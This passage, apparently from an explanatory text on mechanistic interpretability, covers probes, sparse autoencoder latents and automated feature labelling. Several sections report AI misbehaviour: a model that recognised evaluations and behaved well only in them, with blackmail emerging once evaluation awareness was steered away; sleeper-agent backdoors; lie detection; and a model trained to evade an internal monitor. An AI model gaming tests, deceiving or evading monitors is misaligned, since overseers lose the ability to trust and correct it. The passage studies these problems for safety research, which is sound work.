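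The edit must also preserve information about everything else. Harding's example is the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us", where the language model BERT predicts whether the missing verb is "waves" or "wave". Suppose an edit removes information about whether each noun is singular or plural, and BERT then gives the two verbs equal probability. BERT may have been using that information, but the edit could also have caused the result by scrambling information about which words depend on which. One activation pattern can carry several pieces of information, so an edit aimed at one can easily disturb another.

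In principle, the edit has to make every plausible probe for number less certain and leave every plausible probe for other properties unchanged. A probe is plausible if it could stand in for how the later layers read the activation. Harding treats which probes qualify as an open problem and acknowledges that real experiments can only approximate her conditions.

**Misrepresentation.** Suppose the model wrongly favors "are" after "The key near the cabinets", and the latent is at 5. The researcher changes the activation so that probes classify the subject as singular, again leaving other information alone. If the model now favors "is", this suggests that the latent had misrepresented the subject's number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a version that doesn't require a natural error. They would insert information about a property into an input that lacks it, and check whether the model predictably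 makes the corresponding mistake. This is easier to arrange, but it doesn't explain the mistakes the model makes on its own.

Some philosophers would drop this condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has conditions similar to Harding's first two, but argues that a test for representation needn't include the possibility of misrepresentation, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. It also objects to Harding's treatment of representation as relative to a task. Whichever definition is right, looking at errors can help a researcher choose between labels for a feature.

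### Four readings of the latent

The latent was active after "The keys near the cabinet" and inactive after "The key near the cabinet". This fits the reading "plural subject", but it also fits "noun ending in -s", "several objects" and "a plural verb comes next". Three more nouns separate most of these readings. "Children" is plural but doesn't end in -s, "bus" ends in -s but is singular, and "scissors" takes a plural verb even when it refers to one pair. The table shows what each reading predicts if people count as objects.

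| Subject before "near the cabinet" | Plural subject | Noun ending in -s | Several objects | Plural verb comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | active | active | active | active |
| The key | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| The children | active | inactive | active | active |
| The bus | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |
| The scissors (one pair) | active | active | inactive | active |

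Suppose the latent is active after "children" and "scissors" but not after "bus". The interpretation "noun ending in -s" doesn't fit, because "children" doesn't end in -s and "bus" does. "Several objects" doesn't fit either, because "scissors" can refer to one object. "Plural subject" and "a plural verb comes next" both fit all three words. Testing more nouns in the same sentence won't easily distinguish these two, because in ordinary sentences of this kind a plural subject takes a plural verb.

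A question can separate these explanations. In "Will the keys near the cabinet", the subject is plural, but the next verb, which might be "be" or "open", would have the same form if the subject were "the key". "Plural subject" therefore predicts that the latent will be active, while "a plural verb comes next" predicts that it won't be. "The first noun is plural" also predicts that it will be active, so testing that explanation takes a sentence like the earlier "Near the cabinets, the key", where the first noun is plural but the subject is singular.

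Real results may be harder to interpret. Suppose the latent is active after "children" and "scissors", but also after "bus". It may mean "plural subject" and misrepresent "bus" as plural, or it may mean something broader that includes words ending in -s. The model's choice of verb provides some evidence. If the model favors "are" after "The bus near the cabinet", and setting the latent to 0 restores "is", then the later layers were using the latent's activity as a sign of a plural subject, which favors misrepresentation. If the model correctly favors "is" even with the latent active, the later layers may be combining the latent with other information about which words ending in -s are singular, which fits the broader reading better.

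The researcher also needs to intervene on the new sentences, because the latent could be active after every plural subject but affect the verb only after "keys". A feature can respond to a concept without producing the related output. Automated labels are often based only on the inputs that activate a feature, and such labels may be wrong about what the feature does.

### From effect to meaning

Many interpretability claims follow the pattern "changing F changes the output related to C, so F represents C". For the latent, the argument would be:

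1. Setting the latent to 0 makes the model favor "is" over "are".
2. In sentences like these, "are" is correct when the subject is plural and "is" is correct when it is singular.
3. Therefore, the latent represents that the subject is plural.

The conclusion doesn't follow. "Is" and "are" also differ in length, so the same experiment would equally support the claim that the latent represents the length of the next word. An output is related to many things at once, and the argument gives no reason to pick one of them.

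Directions that satisfy the premises without representing anything are also easy to find. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a language model computes the log ratio of the probabilities of "are" and "is" by taking a weighted sum of the entries in its final activation. If adding one unit of some direction raises this sum by 0.5, adding four units raises it by 2, whether or not the activation along that direction ever varied with the subject's number in ordinary text. Nearly every randomly chosen direction has at least a small effect of this kind.

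The missing premise is that the latent affects the verb *because* it carries information about whether the subject is plural. To support this premise, we need evidence that the latent still tracks plural subjects when they don't coincide with rival properties, and that later layers use this information to choose the verb. Even then, the conclusion depends on a theory of content that counts this as enough for representation. On Dretske's theory, we would also need to know how the latent came to have its effect.

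### The strong feature hypothesis

The strong feature hypothesis holds that a network's computation consists of features with simple, human-understandable contents, each with its own direction, so that a large enough catalogue of them would describe the whole model. There is a lot of evidence for a weaker version, that networks represent many things as directions, but this evidence doesn't show that everything in a network works this way.

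There may be no natural list of simple concepts. Suppose a model stores the subject's number (singular or plural) separately from its person (first, second or third), using five directions. An SAE with enough latents could instead learn six, one for each combination, such as "third person plural". The standard sparsity penalty even encourages this, because it is lower when one latent does the job of two perpendicular ones. Each of the six latents would have a clear label, but the labels wouldn't show that the model handles number and person separately. Adding more latents could make this worse.

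Some parts of the computation may also have no meaning that anyone could find from inputs and outputs. The counter mentioned earlier, for example, makes sense only to someone who already understands the procedure it is part of.

A system can behave as if it follows a rule without representing that rule anywhere. In Dennett's example, someone remarks that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description is useful and fits how the program plays, but nothing in the program states this rule. The tendency emerges from many other computations. A language model's tendency to deceive people could arise in the same way, and a search for a "deception" feature might then find nothing.

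How much this matters depends on what researchers want to do. They can find one worrying feature as long as some contents have their own directions, but to show that a model is safe by checking every feature, they need something close to the strong hypothesis to be true.

### Whether usefulness is enough

Some researchers respond to these problems by setting less ambitious goals. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025), explains why the company's mechanistic interpretability team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen because progress on them should indicate progress towards a larger goal.

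The main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, but it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and their understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete. SAEs did no better on this task, despite the effort researchers had put into developing them.

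Nanda and colleagues prefer evidence such as "steering with this vector made from evaluation-related prompts increases blackmail". They consider it weaker evidence to find that an SAE latent is causally meaningful and seems, from the inputs that activate it, to represent evaluation awareness. Their preference is reasonable if the alternative is a label that nobody has tested. The Google DeepMind team had expected probes built on SAE latents to generalise better to unfamiliar data because they were interpretable, but reports that this mostly turned out to be false.

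But a feature that is useful on a proxy task must also be useful in the situation that matters. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception entirely. In the Sonnet 4.5 work they describe, several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being evaluated but did not lead to blackmail. Someone who judged the vectors only by what the model said would have considered them equally good. They also acknowledge that it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour comes from reduced evaluation awareness and not from a side effect of the intervention.

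They recommend continuing to look for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, for instance by testing on different data. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pragmatic approach, objects that this doesn't explain how researchers would notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking its goal.

The pragmatic approach and the search for content often lead to the same experiments. Trying the latent on "children", "bus" and "scissors" tests both whether "plural subject" is the right label and whether the latent will still be useful for controlling verbs in unfamiliar sentences. The two approaches differ when nobody can run the relevant test, as with deception by a model that doesn't exist yet. A vector's success on today's models is some evidence that it will work on a future one, but the strength of that evidence depends on why it worked, particularly whether it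 responds to deception or to something that merely accompanies deception in current models.

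## Decoding a property from activations

Researchers often try probing first because it needs only labelled inputs and the activations they produce, and doesn't require editing the network. Most attempts to detect lies from a model's internal state use probing.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer's activations carry the number of the subject. She collects a few thousand sentences like "The keys near the cabinet" and marks each subject as plural (1) or singular (0). She runs the model on each sentence, saves the activation $a$ at one layer and one token, and fits a logistic regression:

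$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the subject is plural. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the correct labels get high probabilities, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. With the activation (3, 4), the weights (0.6, 0.8) and $b = -2.5$, the weighted sum is 5 and $p$ is about 0.92. If the weighted sum were 0, $p$ would be about 0.08.

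A linear probe's weights define a direction, so the probe also provides a candidate feature. Subtracting the average activation for singular subjects from the average for plural subjects gives a direction more simply, without fitting a probe.

She then scores the probe on sentences she kept out of training. If "keys" appears in both sets, the probe may succeed by recognising the word, so it is better to use different nouns in each set. Accuracy also needs a baseline, since a probe that always predicts "singular" will be right 90% of the time if 90% of the test sentences have singular subjects. Many papers instead report the AUC (also called AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

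If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about number. This is an association, so it doesn't establish that the model uses that information. Joshi and colleagues point to cases in which a linear probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. One possible reason is that the probe computes the property itself, from information that the model never combines in that way. Another is that the property is easy to read from the activations but later layers don't use it.

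### Control tasks

A powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself, using a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag. "Cabinet" might always count as an adverb, for example. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and measures it on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

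| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger MLP was almost as accurate on arbitrary tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo's activations are organised by part of speech. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

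This reasoning assumes that activations can't already contain the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes that assumption. Its probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by that gap, called selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. If the probe alone were responsible for its success on random labels, it should succeed on them whichever activations it reads.

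Control tasks are probably most useful when they test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

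### Properties the task never needed

A selective probe can still find information that the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They built a training set in which every sentence had a singular subject, so grammatical number could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample of ordinary sentences.

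Probes could recover whether the subject was singular or plural about equally well from networks trained only on singular subjects and from networks trained in the ordinary way. For one type of network, accuracy was 78.9% after singular-only training and 81.5% after ordinary training, where chance was 50%. Results were similar for tense and for the number of the object.

This is partly because the networks started from word embeddings (a list of numbers for each word) that earlier training on other text had shaped. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same type of network from random embeddings, accuracy fell to about 69%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not the task involved number.

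They then tried an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, though it was irrelevant to the answer. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance, but less well in smaller networks. Networks with spare capacity seem able to encode properties of the input that are irrelevant to the task.

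Language models need grammatical number to predict verbs, but their later layers may not read it from the same place a probe does.

### Removing what the probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly, by deleting what a probe finds and measuring how much worse the model gets. To delete a probe direction $w$ from an activation $a$, they subtract the part of $a$ that lies along it:

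$$\tilde{a} = a - \frac{a \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Removing the component of the activation (3, 4) along the direction (1, 1) gives (3, 4) − 3.5 × (1, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5), whose weighted sum with weights (1, 1) is zero. A new probe can often decode the property along another direction, so researchers repeat the procedure until linear probes do no better than always guessing the most common label.

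They applied this to the activations from which BERT predicts words. With the activations intact, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words it was predicting were included in its input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
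|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part of speech damaged word prediction far more than removing random directions did, so part of speech clearly matters here. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, but removing them did no damage. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and word prediction after removal was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a real correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a property can be decodable without affecting the output at that point.

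The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage.

The null result for phrase boundaries also has limits. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance doesn't prove that a model ignores a property, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

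A probe's failure does not prove that the activations lack information about a property. Suppose two activation entries are each 0 or 1, and the property is present when exactly one of them is 1. No linear probe can classify all four cases correctly, but a small nonlinear network can, and so could the language model's later layers.

### Probes for truth

If a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, a probe might reveal when the model is asserting something it represents as false. Several groups trained probes for this purpose. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports that Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann later tested one set of these probes on statements containing "not" and found that the probes failed to generalise to them.

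Negated statements are a good test of whether a probe detects truth or only association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true. A probe that responds to the association will label both true. Probes that respond to how probable the text is have the same problem. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations.

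Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using simple, unambiguous statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers. In the two larger models they studied, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data made probes more accurate on other negated statements. A probe trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true from false where truth and probability were negatively correlated, so the truth probes were not just detecting plausibility.

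They also added the probe directions to the activations of false statements, scoring the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as it does true ones). In LLaMA-2-13B, with training data that included negations, a direction based on the difference between averages scored 0.85 and one from logistic regression scored 0.33, even though the two probes had very similar accuracy on the test statements. The direction for likely text, when also based on the difference between averages, scored 0.70 despite being poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. This may be because truth and probability are correlated in the translation statements they tested.

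Marks and Tegmark conclude that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of factual statements along a direction in their activations. For simple statements in the LLaMA-2 family, it seems reasonable to say that truth can be decoded along this direction and that the direction has a causal effect. It is less certain that the direction represents truth specifically, because, as they acknowledge, statements this uncontroversial can't separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

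*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why such a direction might exist. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions of subsequent text. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models. If real models learn the distinction for this reason, the direction might track something like the reliability of the surrounding text, which usually, but not always, coincides with truth.

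### Probes for lies

A truth probe is not enough to detect lies, because a model that says something false may be mistaken. Researchers therefore need examples in which the model says something it believes is false. For these examples, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. But a probe trained on such examples could learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie, so the study's design includes tests on up to three other kinds of lie, depending on the model.

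Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that this kind of change greatly affects lie detection. He compared four detectors: two activation probes, a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities, and a judge that reads the model's written reasoning. Across 31 open models, when prompts induced the lying, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. He then tested the detectors on 13 models that had acquired hidden beliefs through training, after verifying these beliefs in the models' written reasoning and checking that they carried over to new tasks.

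The probes and the probability classifier did much worse on these models. Only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies). Part of its advantage is an artefact, because checking beliefs through written reasoning favours models whose reasoning reveals that they are lying. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

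### Probes built on SAE latents

The Google DeepMind team had hoped that SAE latents would make probes work better on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

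One study tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes help in practice by simulating a researcher who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to test data. With plenty of balanced data, adding SAE probes to five standard methods made the average result slightly worse. Adding them also didn't improve the average result when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression on the raw activations.

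The researchers also changed the data between training and testing on eight datasets, for instance by translating the text. SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression under these changes. In one case, a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 after translation into French. It was not active on the French phrase at all, so it was narrower than its label. The probes' use of irrelevant latents explained little of the problem, because removing those latents recovered only a little of the lost performance.

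Weak baselines can hide results like these. SAE probes outperformed standard probes on 19.6% of datasets when the SAE probes could use every token in the text and the standard probes could use only the last one. When both could use every token, the share fell to 8.7%.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer a simple explanation in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. An SAE only approximately reconstructs an activation, so its latents lack some information. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified in advance. An example from Kantamneni and colleagues fits this argument. On a dataset of human and AI-written text, a latent that responds mainly to punctuation had an AUC of 0.82, which led them to notice that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. But they could reach the same conclusion by looking at where an ordinary probe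 was most active.

SAEs may still find real features despite these results. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a perfect list of the model's features might give only a mild advantage in probing.

### Probes as monitors

A probe can warn about a model's behaviour without detecting anything that causes it, just as a smoke detector is useful even though smoke doesn't cause fires. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until the prompt contains a trigger, such as the year 2024.

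MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector without using the trigger or any examples of the harmful behaviour. They asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the resulting activations as a direction. This direction identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. They attribute this to the trigger changing the activations so much that many directions would have separated triggered from untriggered inputs. The result is therefore poor evidence that this direction represents "danger", but the direction is still useful for catching these models.

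A monitor needs a low enough error rate on the inputs it will encounter. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are dangerous, and a probe flags 99% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest. It will flag 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. That is too many false alarms to block flagged requests automatically, but the probe still reduces the million requests to about 10,000 for a slower, more careful check.

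A probe used as a monitor also has to stay correlated with the property it detects. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to evade the paper's own internal readout, and recommends using the readout alongside other checks. If a model's behaviour doesn't depend on the information a probe reads, further training could remove that information without changing the behaviour. Evidence that the model relies on the information would give some reason to expect the monitor to keep working, though the model could also learn to store it in a form the probe can't read.

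## Naming features from the inputs that activate them

A researcher trains a probe to detect a property chosen in advance. Training an SAE instead produces tens of thousands of latents, and the researcher doesn't know what most of them respond to. Reading the most strongly activating texts for every latent would take too long, so researchers typically have a language model write the labels.

### How automated labelling works

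The best-known version of this comes from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their procedure has four steps for each neuron:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large body of text and collect the passages on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show GPT-4 these passages, with the neuron's activation beside each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
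3. Give GPT-4 the description and some passages without the activations, and have it predict the activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the label's score.

For the latent in the running example, step 2 might produce the label "plural subject". GPT-4 would then predict a high activation for "The keys near the cabinet" and a low one for "The key near the cabinet". A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and a score near 0 means the label doesn't help predict them.

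More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI's summary of the work says that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did.

Predicting a number for every token is expensive, so newer methods give a language model simpler tasks. In "detection", the model uses the label to pick out the passages that contain activating tokens. In "fuzzing", it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. The research group EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

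All these scores measure how well a label predicts when a feature is active, not what the feature does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, and the label "full stops" would score well in either case.

### How a bad label can get a good score

Suppose that another latent in the same SAE is most active in passages about door keys, so GPT-4 labels it "keys that open locks". To keep the arithmetic short, give each passage a single activation. Over 100,000 passages, the researcher finds the following:

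| Latent's activation | Passages | About keys that open locks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 900 | 180 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 120 |
| 0 | 95,000 | 0 |

The label "keys that open locks" fits all of the 100 passages that activate the latent most strongly. But the latent is active on 5,000 passages, and only 400 of them are about keys that open locks. The rest mention key arguments, musical keys and keyboards, so the label is wrong for 92% of the active passages.

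The score can easily fail to reflect this. Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten passages, five from the top and five at random. In this example, the latent has a 77% chance of being inactive on all five random passages. In that case, a label that predicts 10 for the top passages and 0 for the others gets a correlation of 1. If one of the random passages mentions a musical key and has an activation of 3, the correlation drops only to 0.98.

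The latent has many weak activations, and together they make up much of its total activation. Summed over all the passages, its activation is 7,700, of which passages about keys that open locks contribute 1,660, or 22%. The label therefore misses most of what the latent contributes, unless weak activations affect the model less than their size suggests.

A label can also be too broad. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but its score drops only if one of the five random passages mentions 2001. If one passage in a thousand mentions it, the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%.

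One study tested 300 labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, all with original scores of at least 0.8, for two kinds of error: text that the label covers but that doesn't activate the neuron, and text that activates the neuron but that the label doesn't cover. For each label, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write examples of what it covers, and they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on 64% of the examples that their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the examples that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Labels with higher original scores did no better in this test (the correlation was −0.1), but all the labels had high scores, which left little room for a correlation to appear.

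Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect the matching behaviour. Suppose a neuron has the label "years" and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron encodes the year, replacing its activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". They ran such tests on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, replacing the activations of groups of neurons with related labels.

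On most tasks, the neurons with the highest-scoring labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons. Those with labels about numbers had somewhat more effect than random ones. Neurons that Huang and colleagues chose directly, by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words, had far larger effects. So the activations helped identify which neurons matter, but the labels lost much of that information. No single neuron changed the model's answer on any task they tried. This is weaker evidence against the labels, because a neuron can carry information about the year and still have too little influence to change the answer alone.

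Labels written in English are often vague. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't specify whether the neuron should respond to all Italian food or only to pizza ingredients, so two people could test it and disagree about whether it passed.

More capable models write better labels, but the labels could still be much better. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, had a language model write new texts from each label and checked whether the latent was active on them. For two layers of Gemma-2-9B, the default labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, scored 21 and 28 out of 100. Labels by GPT-5 scored 39 and 49. He, Zhao and colleagues also trained their own labelling model, using the activations as a reward. Its labels scored 46 and 55, but the training rewarded roughly what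 the test measures.

One example is a latent whose default label was about web development and programming instructions. A text that fit this label, about an HTML template, gave an activation of 0. The new label mentioned the Dart programming language, and a text based on it gave an activation of 136, compared with a previously recorded maximum of 81. The new label therefore describes something that activates the latent. But the test can't show whether a label is too narrow, since a narrow label like "keys that open locks" would pass easily. Steering with the latent separately tests whether the label also fits the latent's effect on the output.

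### One direction, several meanings

A label can also depend on which texts the researcher searched, and someone who searches only one dataset may be confident in a label that another dataset wouldn't support. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neuron 221 in BERT's final layer using sentences from several sources. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase.

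To find out how common this is, annotators read sets of ten sentences and recorded whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. They didn't know whether a set consisted of top sentences or random ones.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
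| At random | 29 | 14% |

Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

The result for random directions is the most worrying because it means a clear pattern in the top sentences is no evidence that a direction is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's activations, where sentences with similar content lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so switching datasets changes which group of similar sentences is furthest along a given direction.

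The "neurons" in this study are entries of BERT's final activation vector, not MLP neurons, so we can infer little about MLP neurons from the result. It is more relevant to directions that researchers find in the residual stream. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any label on several datasets. For the latent in the running example, sentences of the form "The … near the …" would count as only one dataset.

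### Feature absorption

A feature's top examples don't include the inputs on which it should have been active but wasn't. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that training for sparsity causes such failures to activate whenever one concept is a special case of another.

Suppose a model represents "plural subject" and "the word 'keys'" along two perpendicular directions, and that "keys" is always a plural subject in the training text. When "keys" appears, the activation has a component of size 1 along each direction. An SAE with one latent for each concept would need both latents at 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the "keys" latent instead pointed halfway between the two directions, it could be active at about 1.41 while the "plural subject" latent stayed at zero. The reconstruction would be just as good, and the penalty would drop to 1.41λ. Training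 therefore favours an SAE whose "keys" latent absorbs the more general feature, leaving the "plural subject" latent active after "dogs" and "children" but not after "keys".

Chanin and colleagues first demonstrated this with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only with another, the latent for the more general feature did not activate whenever the more specific feature was present.

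The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of S words detected). But it was inactive on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a linear probe on the same layer classified it correctly. A latent for variants of the word "short" was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

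Ablating the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. Ablation no longer had a significant effect after the probe's direction was removed from the latent. So the model was getting the information "starts with S" from a latent that would have been labeled "short".

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. The tests on language models used the spelling of single words, where the correct answer is always clear. Gaps in when a latent activates would be much harder to notice for more abstract concepts. A latent labelled "deception" might be inactive during some common type of deception that has its own latent, and someone monitoring only the first latent would miss that type.

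Absorption can also mislead someone who runs an ablation. If a latent for "keys" has absorbed the plural feature, ablating the "plural subject" latent after "The keys near the cabinet" will change nothing, because that latent is already at zero. This will happen even if the model uses the subject's number to choose the verb.

### Good scores from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether SAEs would also produce well-labelled latents in untrained networks. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, one of which kept the trained word embeddings. As a control, they gave a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation. Llama 3.1 70B then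 labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained versions had a clearer advantage in small models. This fits an earlier study of one-layer transformers, where label scores separated trained networks from random ones.

Labels for a random network's latents can score well because they can be correct. A random transformer still turns each occurrence of "keys" into similar activations, so an SAE can find a latent for "keys", and the label "the word 'keys'" will accurately predict when it is active. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to be active on only one or a few distinct tokens, while latents in the later layers of trained models were active on a wider range of tokens. A high average score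 therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned, but what the labels describe might. For example, a network with random embeddings would be unlikely to have a latent for plural nouns that is active after "children" and "scissors" but not after "bus".

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a general statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for making a large number of comparisons. The paper recommends running the same analysis on $B$ randomised networks and computing

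$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

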